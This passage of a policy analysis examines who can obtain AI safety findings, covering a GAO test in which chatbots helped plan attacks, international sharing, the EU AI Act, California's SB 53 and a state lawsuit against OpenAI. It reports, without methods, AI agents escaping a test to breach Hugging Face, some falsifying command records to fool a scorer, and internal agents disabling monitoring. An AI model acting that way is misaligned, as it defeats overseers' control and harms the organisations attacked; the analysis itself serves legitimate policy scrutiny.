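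The argument for withholding the methods is convincing, because a working set of prompts would be immediately useful to an attacker and readers do not need them to understand the result. The argument for withholding the platforms' names is weaker. Naming them would tell an attacker which platform had helped with which kind of plan, but all four had failed. A better reason to withhold the names is that readers would have ranked the platforms. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons.

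Leaving out the platforms' names matters less to readers than it might have, because every platform failed. A bank that uses Claude knows that Claude gave investigators usable information in less than 12 hours, whichever letter the report gave it. If three had failed and one had held out, the letters would have hidden which one, the most useful fact in the report. The letters do hide some differences in how the companies reacted. One suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended, and two removed parts of the chat histories, though the auditors could not tell whether that was a safety measure or an error. Naming the companies that did these things would be useful to customers and would give attackers little help.

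Other claims are harder to check. The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. GAO pointed OpenAI to the methodology section, but only someone with the transcripts could tell whether the objection was right. The judgement that the plans were viable rests partly on experts GAO consulted, and GAO changed some of the verification steps for safety.

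Anthropic raised the most important question, which is whether the chatbots gave the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. Full access to the transcripts would not answer it, because GAO would also have needed a second group of investigators working without chatbots. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

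At least one developer saw much more than the public did. OpenAI tested its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the requests behind 325 responses and said the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the report did not independently verify this. Without the prompts, the public cannot check the government's claim about the old models or OpenAI's claim about the new one.

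Repeating tests independently can partly make up for lack of access to GAO's prompts. In a separate exercise, AISI's staff broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours without those prompts, and they say they have found major gaps in every leading model they tested. Their results make GAO's main finding much easier to believe. But only organisations with skilled staff can repeat such tests, and many states have no such organisation.

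GAO could also share its prompts with foreign institutes in confidence, so they could check whether the same weaknesses put their own cities at risk. Publishing the prompts would be dangerous, but that is not a reason to withhold them from an institute that can keep them safe.

### What governments share with one another

The most obvious channel for sharing findings between states is the international network of AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 with members including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Its members mainly exchange methods. Its first joint test used a Meta model that anyone could download, so the institutes didn't need the developer's permission. Several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. In April 2026 Britain promised to publish guidance on testing models when the institutes met in July, according to ARY News'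 *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Agreements between pairs of countries are similar in content. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, Britain and Norway said in November that they would explore "the sharing of best practices" and exchange knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The statement does not commit Britain to giving Norway the results for any particular model, let alone transcripts. AISI may not be free to share them, since its own access depends on agreements with the developers. The United States and Britain have gone further and run joint evaluations, so both governments see the results.

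The International AI Safety Report reaches many more countries. Around 100 experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. Anyone can read it for free. It summarises research and does not test models itself, so it depends heavily on what developers and institutes choose to publish. The UN's scientific panel on AI has the same limitation. Its 40 members prepare an annual summary of existing research for all UN member states and cannot require a company or government to give them data.

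After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It could be valuable if an AI agent from one country attacked something in the other and each government suspected the other of hostile intent. But the channel connects only those two governments, so Australia would have learned about the Medicare breach through it only if one of them had passed the news on.

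Nearly everyone can get general knowledge through these channels, but almost nobody can get specific findings. A health ministry in a poor country can learn how to test a model and why experts are worried, but not that a particular model can break into the software the country's hospitals use.

### Equal access or allies first

Suppose AISI finds that a new model can break into a widely used hospital records system. The software's maker will need some weeks to fix the flaw. AISI could tell only the maker, or the maker and Britain's allies, or every government whose hospitals run the software.

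Telling every government about a flaw is risky because each extra recipient could leak it, and some governments run hacking operations and might use it. If it leaked before the repair was ready, hospitals everywhere would suffer, probably for longer in poor countries. The developer or the US government might also stop giving models to AISI if it thought AISI passed sensitive results to unfriendly states. Poor countries would benefit from the repair even if nobody had told them about the flaw.

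These are good arguments for sharing the details of an unrepaired flaw with few recipients, but they do not show that the recipients should be allies. An ally with careless officials may protect the details less well than a neutral country with a good cyber agency. Alliances have also been an unreliable guide to who gets access. Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, yet the American restrictions affected it twice in four months.

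Poor states have a strong claim to the rest of the findings because they run much of the same software with fewer people to defend it. But they have little to bargain with, whereas Britain could send a minister to lobby the White House and offer the work of a respected institute. The UN recognised a similar claim in its 1986 rule on satellite data, which entitles a state to data that other countries' satellites collect about its territory.

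Delay also harms these states more than it may seem. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A restricted model therefore gives defenders a few months' warning of what any attacker may soon be able to download. If allies get that warning in the first week and other states get it half a year later, the other states will learn of the danger at roughly the time attackers can use it against them.

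A fair arrangement could send every government the conclusion, the kinds of system at risk and the steps that reduce the risk, all on the same day. Only those who must repair the flaw would have the working attack. This would cost little beyond what AISI already spends on its reports. States without experts would need help to act on the information. Burnham offered some in November, when he said he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

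Burnham also wants the G20 to agree on a compact in 2027. One of its four principles is that developers should be open about what they know, so that governments and the public hear about the risks. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that the compact has no settled form yet and would need the consent of both the United States and China. Most poor countries are not members of the G20, so the compact would entitle them to findings only if its members chose to extend it.

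## European law on reports to the regulator and summaries for the public

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that sells its most capable models in the EU must give safety evidence to a regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission (the EU's executive). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand more evidence and fine companies that refuse. Its legal powers are much stronger than those of Britain's AISI, which tests models with developers' consent. But most of what the AI Office receives is confidential, and neither a hospital that has been hacked nor a foreign government can demand a copy.

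### What the developer sends to the AI Office

A hypothetical developer is about to launch a model that is good at breaking into hospital record systems. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

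The Act describes these duties in a few lines. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets them out in detail. The Code is voluntary. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 but can show its compliance in another way. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is too generous in describing signing as bringing a "presumption of conformity".

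A signatory first writes a framework, a general account of how it handles systemic risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It then writes a model report on the particular model, describing its behaviour, test results and safeguards, and the reasons for launching it. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

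Random selection prevents the developer from choosing flattering transcripts, but five may be too few to reveal a problem. If the practice network crashed in 10% of the attempts, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five showed a crash. The AI Office would then have no particular reason to ask for more transcripts.

The developer must submit its model report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may extend the deadline by up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and provides an interim report, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before the regulator has the full evidence. The developer may redact only what national security laws require it to redact. That exception could matter if the US government, which restricted two models in June 2026, also restricted what American companies may tell foreign regulators about them.

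| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of confirmation | A summary, under certain conditions |
| Model report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later | A summary, under certain conditions |
| Outside evaluator's report | With the model report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow | Whatever the evaluator is free to publish |
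| First report of a serious cyber breach | Within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved | Nothing |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach on 11 August. If the Code had covered that incident, its deadline for cyber breaches would have required OpenAI to tell the AI Office by 16 August, 25 days before Services Australia heard. But the Code does not require the developer to tell the victim.

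Samwald and colleagues add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that developers need to keep records before anything goes wrong because the evidence may otherwise be lost or overwritten. These points partly address the worry that a duty to disclose would lead developers to keep fewer logs.

### The outside evaluation and the public summary

A developer that signs the safety chapter also commits to having qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer relying on the second exception must explain why in the model report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether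 the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can do this work. But the developer writes the call and largely sets the terms, so a shortage of applicants may mean that the terms were bad. The AI Office can see the explanation and object, but outsiders may not know that no independent evaluator tested the model.

Under the Code, the developer gives the regulator any available report from an outside evaluator, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluator keeps control over publication. The Code therefore leaves most of the contract terms at Anthropic and OpenAI unchanged, including the restrictive ones.

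Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove "sensitive commercial information" and material that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary of a model report must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The developer need not publish this summary if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

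The developer initially decides whether a summary is necessary. An outsider who disagrees would have to argue that publishing one would help people assess or reduce the risk, which is difficult without knowing what the risk is. Even for the hospital model, the developer might answer that it had told the software's maker privately and that nobody else needed to know.

Under the Code, nobody outside the company has to confirm that the summary is fair, and the developer does not have to mark what it removed. The Digital Services Act, a stricter EU law, requires large online platforms to publish audits by outside firms.

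### What the AI Office can demand, and what it must keep secret

If the model report is not enough, the Commission may request any further information it needs to check compliance, under *Article 91* of the Act as amended in July 2026. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may test the model itself, after consulting a board of member states, if the information it has gathered is "insufficient" or to investigate systemic risks "at Union level".

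*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for such tests. The European Commission can order access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), and to "all levels of access granted to employees". OpenAI's November agreements gave outside evaluators much less access than this. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are looking at.

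The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors in the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo have worked with several developers, which would count against them but not automatically exclude them. The rule is sensible, but it may exclude many of the people who know how to do the testing. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

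The AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Articles 91 and 92, which give it powers over models, mention neither inspections nor interviews. An investigation of a model therefore depends more on what the developer hands over, and the developer risks a fine if that information is wrong or incomplete.

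Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect confidentiality. It protects "confidential business information or trade secrets", source code, public and national security, and the Commission's own investigations. The authorities must also delete data they no longer need, so the regulator's copy may be gone by the time a victim asks for it.

This duty makes sense because a developer that expected competitors to see its model report would write a vaguer one, and the AI Office would know less. But the duty gives trade secrets more protection than results that are merely embarrassing.

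The implementing regulation has a procedure for deciding which material is confidential, at least once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted version with a brief, non-confidential description of each removed passage. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. It can also disclose confidential material where there is "an overriding interest", after giving the company a week to object. None of the published evaluation contracts gives a third party a similar power to rule on confidentiality. But outsiders cannot make the Commission use the procedure.

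A developer has a right to see the Commission's file once it has received the Commission's preliminary findings against it. Normally, a few named outside lawyers and experts get the complete documents and may not show them to the developer. A hospital that is the victim of an attack has no such right. If it voluntarily sends the Commission its server logs to support a case, it agrees that the developer's side may be given access to them, but it gets no access to the developer's logs. Outside lawyers and experts could easily examine the developer's logs for the hospital on the same terms, which would let it check the developer's account without seeing the developer's secrets itself.

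### Who can prompt the AI Office to act

The AI Office can act on its own initiative, and the Act also lets two groups formally call for action on a model's systemic risks.

Downstream providers, businesses that build an AI system on someone else's model, can complain to the European Commission that the model's developer has broken its obligations. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a reasoned complaint with enough information for the Commission to assess it. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the complainant's views before closing them. Developers must also give some technical documentation directly to downstream providers. A software company that builds a hospital assistant on a model, for example, is entitled to information about the model's capabilities and limits, but not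 to the model report.

The other group is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that a majority of members must agree, so an alert needs 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. This is probably the best way for people outside the Commission to get evidence examined, but the panel too is bound by confidentiality.

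Everyone else has a weaker position. Any person or organisation may complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. A hospital attacked by an AI agent therefore cannot use the tool to complain that a developer failed to control systemic risk, although it can use it to complain about an unlabelled chatbot. It can still write to the AI Office, but without the standing of a formal complainant. Employees of developers and others who work with them can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

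| Who | What they can formally do about a model's systemic risks | What findings they can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream provider | Complain to the Commission | Some technical documentation from the developer |
| Scientific panel | Issue an alert, or ask the Commission to request information | Information it needs for its tasks, through the Commission |
| Developer's staff and contractors | Report a violation anonymously | None |
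| Hacked company or member of the public | Nothing specific | None under the AI Act |
| Government outside the EU | Nothing specific | None |

Governments outside the EU can at most hope for cooperation. Article 78 allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement adequately protects it. If the AI Office obtained the logs of the Medicare breach, it could share them with Australia under such an agreement, but Australia could not require it to. A state without an agreement, or without a regulator to sign one, would be even less likely to get them.

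Individuals have one related right, which is to ask an organisation to explain the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in an important decision about them, such as a refusal of credit. The explanation would cover only that decision and would not include the developer's test results. The EU has postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027.

### The first requests for information

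The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

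The requests were probably binding, although each was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but must not answer it misleadingly. Article 91 has no optional version, and the developer "shall supply the information requested". A developer that ignores an Article 91 request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

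The Commission did not name the companies it questioned, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes. Outsiders therefore could not tell which developers faced questions about safety and which had only been late with a summary.

In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask for more details about the summer's breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, more than four months after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. On 16 November the AI Office had discussed AI incidents and its enforcement work with the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

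Unnamed sources told Bloomberg in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it does open proceedings, the rules on redaction and access to the file will apply for the first time.

The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

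This reading fits the law's purpose, because the exemption for tests was presumably meant for tests that stay inside the laboratory. But it is broad, and a court might not accept it. The Commission has a safer case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market when it took part in the attack. If the exemption covers the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, OpenAI may not have had to send the AI Office a model report on it. If it sent none, nobody could obtain one from the Commission.

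### Asking the Commission for a model report

Where a report exists, people can request it under Regulation 1049/2001, a general law that gives EU citizens, residents and organisations a right of access to documents held by the Commission, including those it received from companies. The Commission has long extended this right, on much the same terms, to people and organisations outside the EU. Applicants do not have to give a reason. Electronic access is free, and for longer paper copies the Commission can charge no more than the cost of producing and sending them.

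Suppose a hospital in Lyon asks for the report on a model that can break into its record system. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. Unless the answer is obvious, it must consult the developer, which will probably object. If the Commission refuses, the hospital has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider, and the same time limits apply to the Commission's second answer. The Commission can take up to 60 working days in total, or about 12 weeks, without missing a deadline, but it often takes longer. In 2023 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, told the European Parliament that delays in handling requests to reconsider were systemic.

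The most obvious ground for refusal is harm to a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property. This exception applies "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". To rely on it, the Commission must explain specifically how disclosure would harm the developer, and the risk of that harm must be reasonably foreseeable. The hospital would then have to explain why the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm in this case, because a general appeal to transparency is usually not enough.

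The Commission could probably withhold some parts of the report but not others. It could withhold the training methods fairly easily. It could also withhold a working attack on unpatched software, without weighing the public interest in disclosure, because the exception for public security has no public-interest override. The hospital has the best chance of obtaining passages that reveal neither, such as the overall conclusion about cyber risk or a statement that no outside evaluator had tested the model. The Commission must release the parts of a document that no exception covers, so it cannot refuse the whole report because of a few secret pages.

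The law governs access for the public at large. The Commission cannot take the hospital's special need into account or give it a confidential copy, because a document released to one applicant is treated as open to all. All applicants therefore get the same terms, but the Commission has to ask whether it would be safe for an attacker to read the pages, even though the hospital only wanted to read them itself.

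A formal investigation would make access harder, because the same regulation also protects investigations, again unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. For some kinds of case file, such as cartel files, EU courts have let the Commission presume that documents are confidential without examining each one. The courts relied partly on special rules that give only certain parties access to the file. The AI Act's implementing regulation now has similar rules, so the Commission could argue for the same presumption. No court seems to have decided yet whether it applies.

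There also seems to be no published refusal of a request for a model report, or Ombudsman decision on one, as of December 2026. The closest precedent involves iBorderCtrl, a publicly funded project that was testing an AI lie detector on travellers. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, asked an EU agency for documents on the project, which included ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld most of them to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

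In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly for Breyer, finding that the agency should have released more of the general discussion of law and ethics, which was not specific to the product. But the court let the agency withhold the details of the technology. It saw no overriding public interest in releasing them, partly because the public could debate the results once the researchers published them. The EU's highest court rejected Breyer's appeal in 2023.

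That reasoning is weaker for a model already on sale, since people are exposed to it now and the developer may never publish the results. It is more of an obstacle for internal models, because a developer could say, as the agency did, that the work was still research. Given the precedent, applicants would do well to request the general conclusions separately from the technical details.

If the Commission refuses a second time, the hospital can sue in the General Court, which usually takes more than a year. An applicant in the EU can instead complain to the Ombudsman for free, but the Commission does not have to follow the Ombudsman's recommendations. By the end of either process, the developer may well have replaced the model.

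### The Council of Europe convention

A treaty comes closer to recognising affected people as recipients of findings. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 14 covers remedies for human rights violations. It requires states to ensure that developers or users of AI systems that could significantly affect human rights document relevant information and give it to authorised bodies. The information must also be "where appropriate and applicable, made available or communicated to affected persons". It must be sufficient for them to contest a decision made with the system and, where relevant, the use of the system itself.

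This sets a useful standard for judging public summaries. A summary with only high-level descriptions would rarely give people enough information to contest anything. But each state can decide how much to require, because the provision applies only "where appropriate and applicable". It also suits a person refused a benefit by an algorithm much better than a company whose servers an agent has entered. The convention excludes national security activities, and states can choose how to deal with private companies that are not acting for a public authority.

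Like the AI Act, the convention generally exempts research on systems that are not yet in use. Unlike the Act, it expressly removes the exemption for tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore probably cover a test if the agent escaped and read medical records, but it might not if the agent read only aggregate Medicare statistics.

The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign the convention. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and that had not happened by the end of 2025. Even once it is in force, an individual could not use it to sue a developer directly. The EU intends to implement it mainly through the AI Act, so the hospital in Lyon would probably still have to rely on Regulation 1049/2001.

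## State laws in the United States and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The hospital in Lyon can at least ask the European Commission for a developer's model report and demand reasons if the Commission refuses, but a hospital in Fresno could not do the same in California. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes developers publish some safety information and report their worst incidents to a state office, but it exempts the incident reports from public-records requests. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The most promising development in any state for someone who wants evidence about the breaches of 2026 is a lawsuit that California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November under two much older laws.

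### What developers must publish in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control. By the time it releases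 a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Readers can therefore learn whether a developer used outside evaluators, which some companies previously left unclear. But the developer does not have to hire any, name those it hires or publish what they wrote.

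The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. This is stricter than the EU's Code of Practice, which does not require developers to mark what they cut. It is also better than the terms of METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, which barred the evaluators from independently disclosing what OpenAI had redacted.

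However, a summary can leave things out without redacting anything. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests and writes a paragraph about the 35 with reassuring results. The developer then has no redactions to describe or justify. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. But nobody can tell that the paragraph is misleading without seeing the other five tests.

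The law could make some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, and a developer that does not follow its own framework faces a penalty. If Anthropic wrote METR's right to publish into its framework, California could penalise Anthropic for blocking a report. Anthropic could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The risk of a penalty also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

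A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it never releases. Instead, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, so it gets the least information about internal models, although both the Hugging Face and the Medicare breaches involved such models.

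### How far an incident report travels

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

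Few of the known breaches of 2026 clearly meet this definition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage. It might count as deception, since some agents falsified their command records, apparently to fool a scorer. But it is debatable whether this increased catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach does not appear to fit any of the categories.

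A later case looks closer to a critical safety incident. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also reported this to the state as a critical safety incident.

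A hypothetical incident that clearly qualifies for reporting shows the limits of a report. On 1 March 2027, a developer discovers that an agent it was testing has escaped, broken into a Fresno hospital's network and disrupted the system that schedules medication, injuring a patient.

If people are still in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In any case, it must report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but the developer does not have to attach logs.

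The office then reviews the report. The office or the attorney general may send it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. The law does not mention the victim, other states or foreign governments. The office can refuse a public-records request from the hospital or a newspaper because the report is exempt.

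The first public mention of the incident would probably be in the office's annual report to the Legislature and the governor, in early 2028. The report contains only anonymised and aggregated information, so the incident might appear as one case in a total. The hospital could recognise itself there only because it already knew about the attack.

The Legislature says it exempted incident reports because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response if published. That is convincing in the first weeks, when other attackers could use the same flaw. But the exemption has no end date and applies whatever a particular report contains. The European Commission has to explain how releasing a document would do harm, whereas the Californian office only has to point out that the document is an incident report. The Legislature's reason also hardly applies to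 the hospital, which needs the report to respond.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a violation. They can sue a developer that retaliates. This protection does not cover warnings to the hospital, the press or an outside evaluator. It also applies only to employees, so it does not release evaluators such as Apollo Research from the confidentiality terms they have signed.

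### Who can enforce the law

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation. In the EU, by comparison, the maximum fine for ignoring a request from the AI Office is at least €15 million.

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in connection with GPT-5.3-Codex, one of its coding models. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the accusation. The group could not sue under SB 53 and had no right to check its claim against OpenAI's internal records. It could only publish its argument and hope that the attorney general would take up the matter.

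There is a reasonable case for a single enforcer. If anyone could sue over a redaction, developers would face many weak claims, some from competitors looking for secrets, and would probably publish the shortest documents the law allowed. But these problems come from letting anyone sue over anything, so they don't justify barring the hospital from asking a judge for the records of what an agent did on the hospital's own servers.

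*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the thinking behind SB 53, which is that governments know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules and that waiting until they know more could be dangerous. California therefore trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the developers' claims.

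The writers call the law a "critical first step", but they think California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their criticism seems right. The "trust" part of SB 53 is well developed, but the Office of Emergency Services mostly receives short summaries written by the companies it is supposed to check, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the test results behind them.

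The Carnegie report says less about access for victims, at least in its summary, but it predicts that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Some of its contributors have since moved to organizations with an interest in who gets access. One writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

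### Adding auditors

In 2025, the California State Assembly considered a version of SB 53 that would have required developers to have independent audits every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give what a committee analysis called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The enacted law does not include the requirement.

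In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the verification organisations, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

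Staufer and colleagues found that published evaluations almost never explained how the evaluators were chosen and paid. These laws could help with that problem. A hospital deciding whether to believe an audit could check whether the auditor was registered. But neither law, as described, requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor or gives outsiders access to the auditor's report.

AB 1405 may make it harder for outsiders to get findings from auditors. A draft from March 2026 prohibited auditors from disclosing information without authorisation, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary. Confidentiality is a normal professional duty, and developers would not let auditors in without it. But if the final law kept this rule, an auditor who found logs of an attack on a hospital would need permission to tell the hospital.

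Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The White House Accord also lists independent evaluation, but companies can leave the accord without breaking any law. Under an annual requirement, outsiders at least know that an audit should exist. The requirement will help the victim of an attack only if people outside the company can see the auditor's own conclusions and the developer does not make the final decision about what to redact.

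New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. An earlier version also required independent audits, but lawmakers dropped this, possibly in part because of the shortage of qualified auditors that worried the Californian committee. The shorter deadline for incident reports helps New York's officials respond, but it does not give victims a right to the reports.

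The main disclosure duties in California and New York compare as follows:

| Law and document | Recipient | Content | Timing | Redaction or secrecy | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: framework | The public | How the developer manages catastrophic risk | Reviewed yearly, with changes published within 30 days | Developer redacts, and must describe and justify each cut | California attorney general |
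| SB 53: transparency report | The public | Summaries of risk assessments, results and evaluators' involvement | By the model's release | Same as for the framework | California attorney general |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Exempt from records requests | California attorney general |
| SB 53: incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Short statement of what happened | 15 days after discovery | Exempt, apart from anonymised yearly totals | California attorney general |
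| RAISE Act: framework | The public | How the developer manages severe risks | From January 2027 | Developer may redact | New York attorney general |
| RAISE Act: incident report | The state | Description of the incident | Within 72 hours | No right of access for victims | New York attorney general |

An injured person cannot sue for access under either law. She may be able to sue the developer for the injury under ordinary law and then demand documents as part of that case.

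### What California accuses OpenAI of

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for evidence, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

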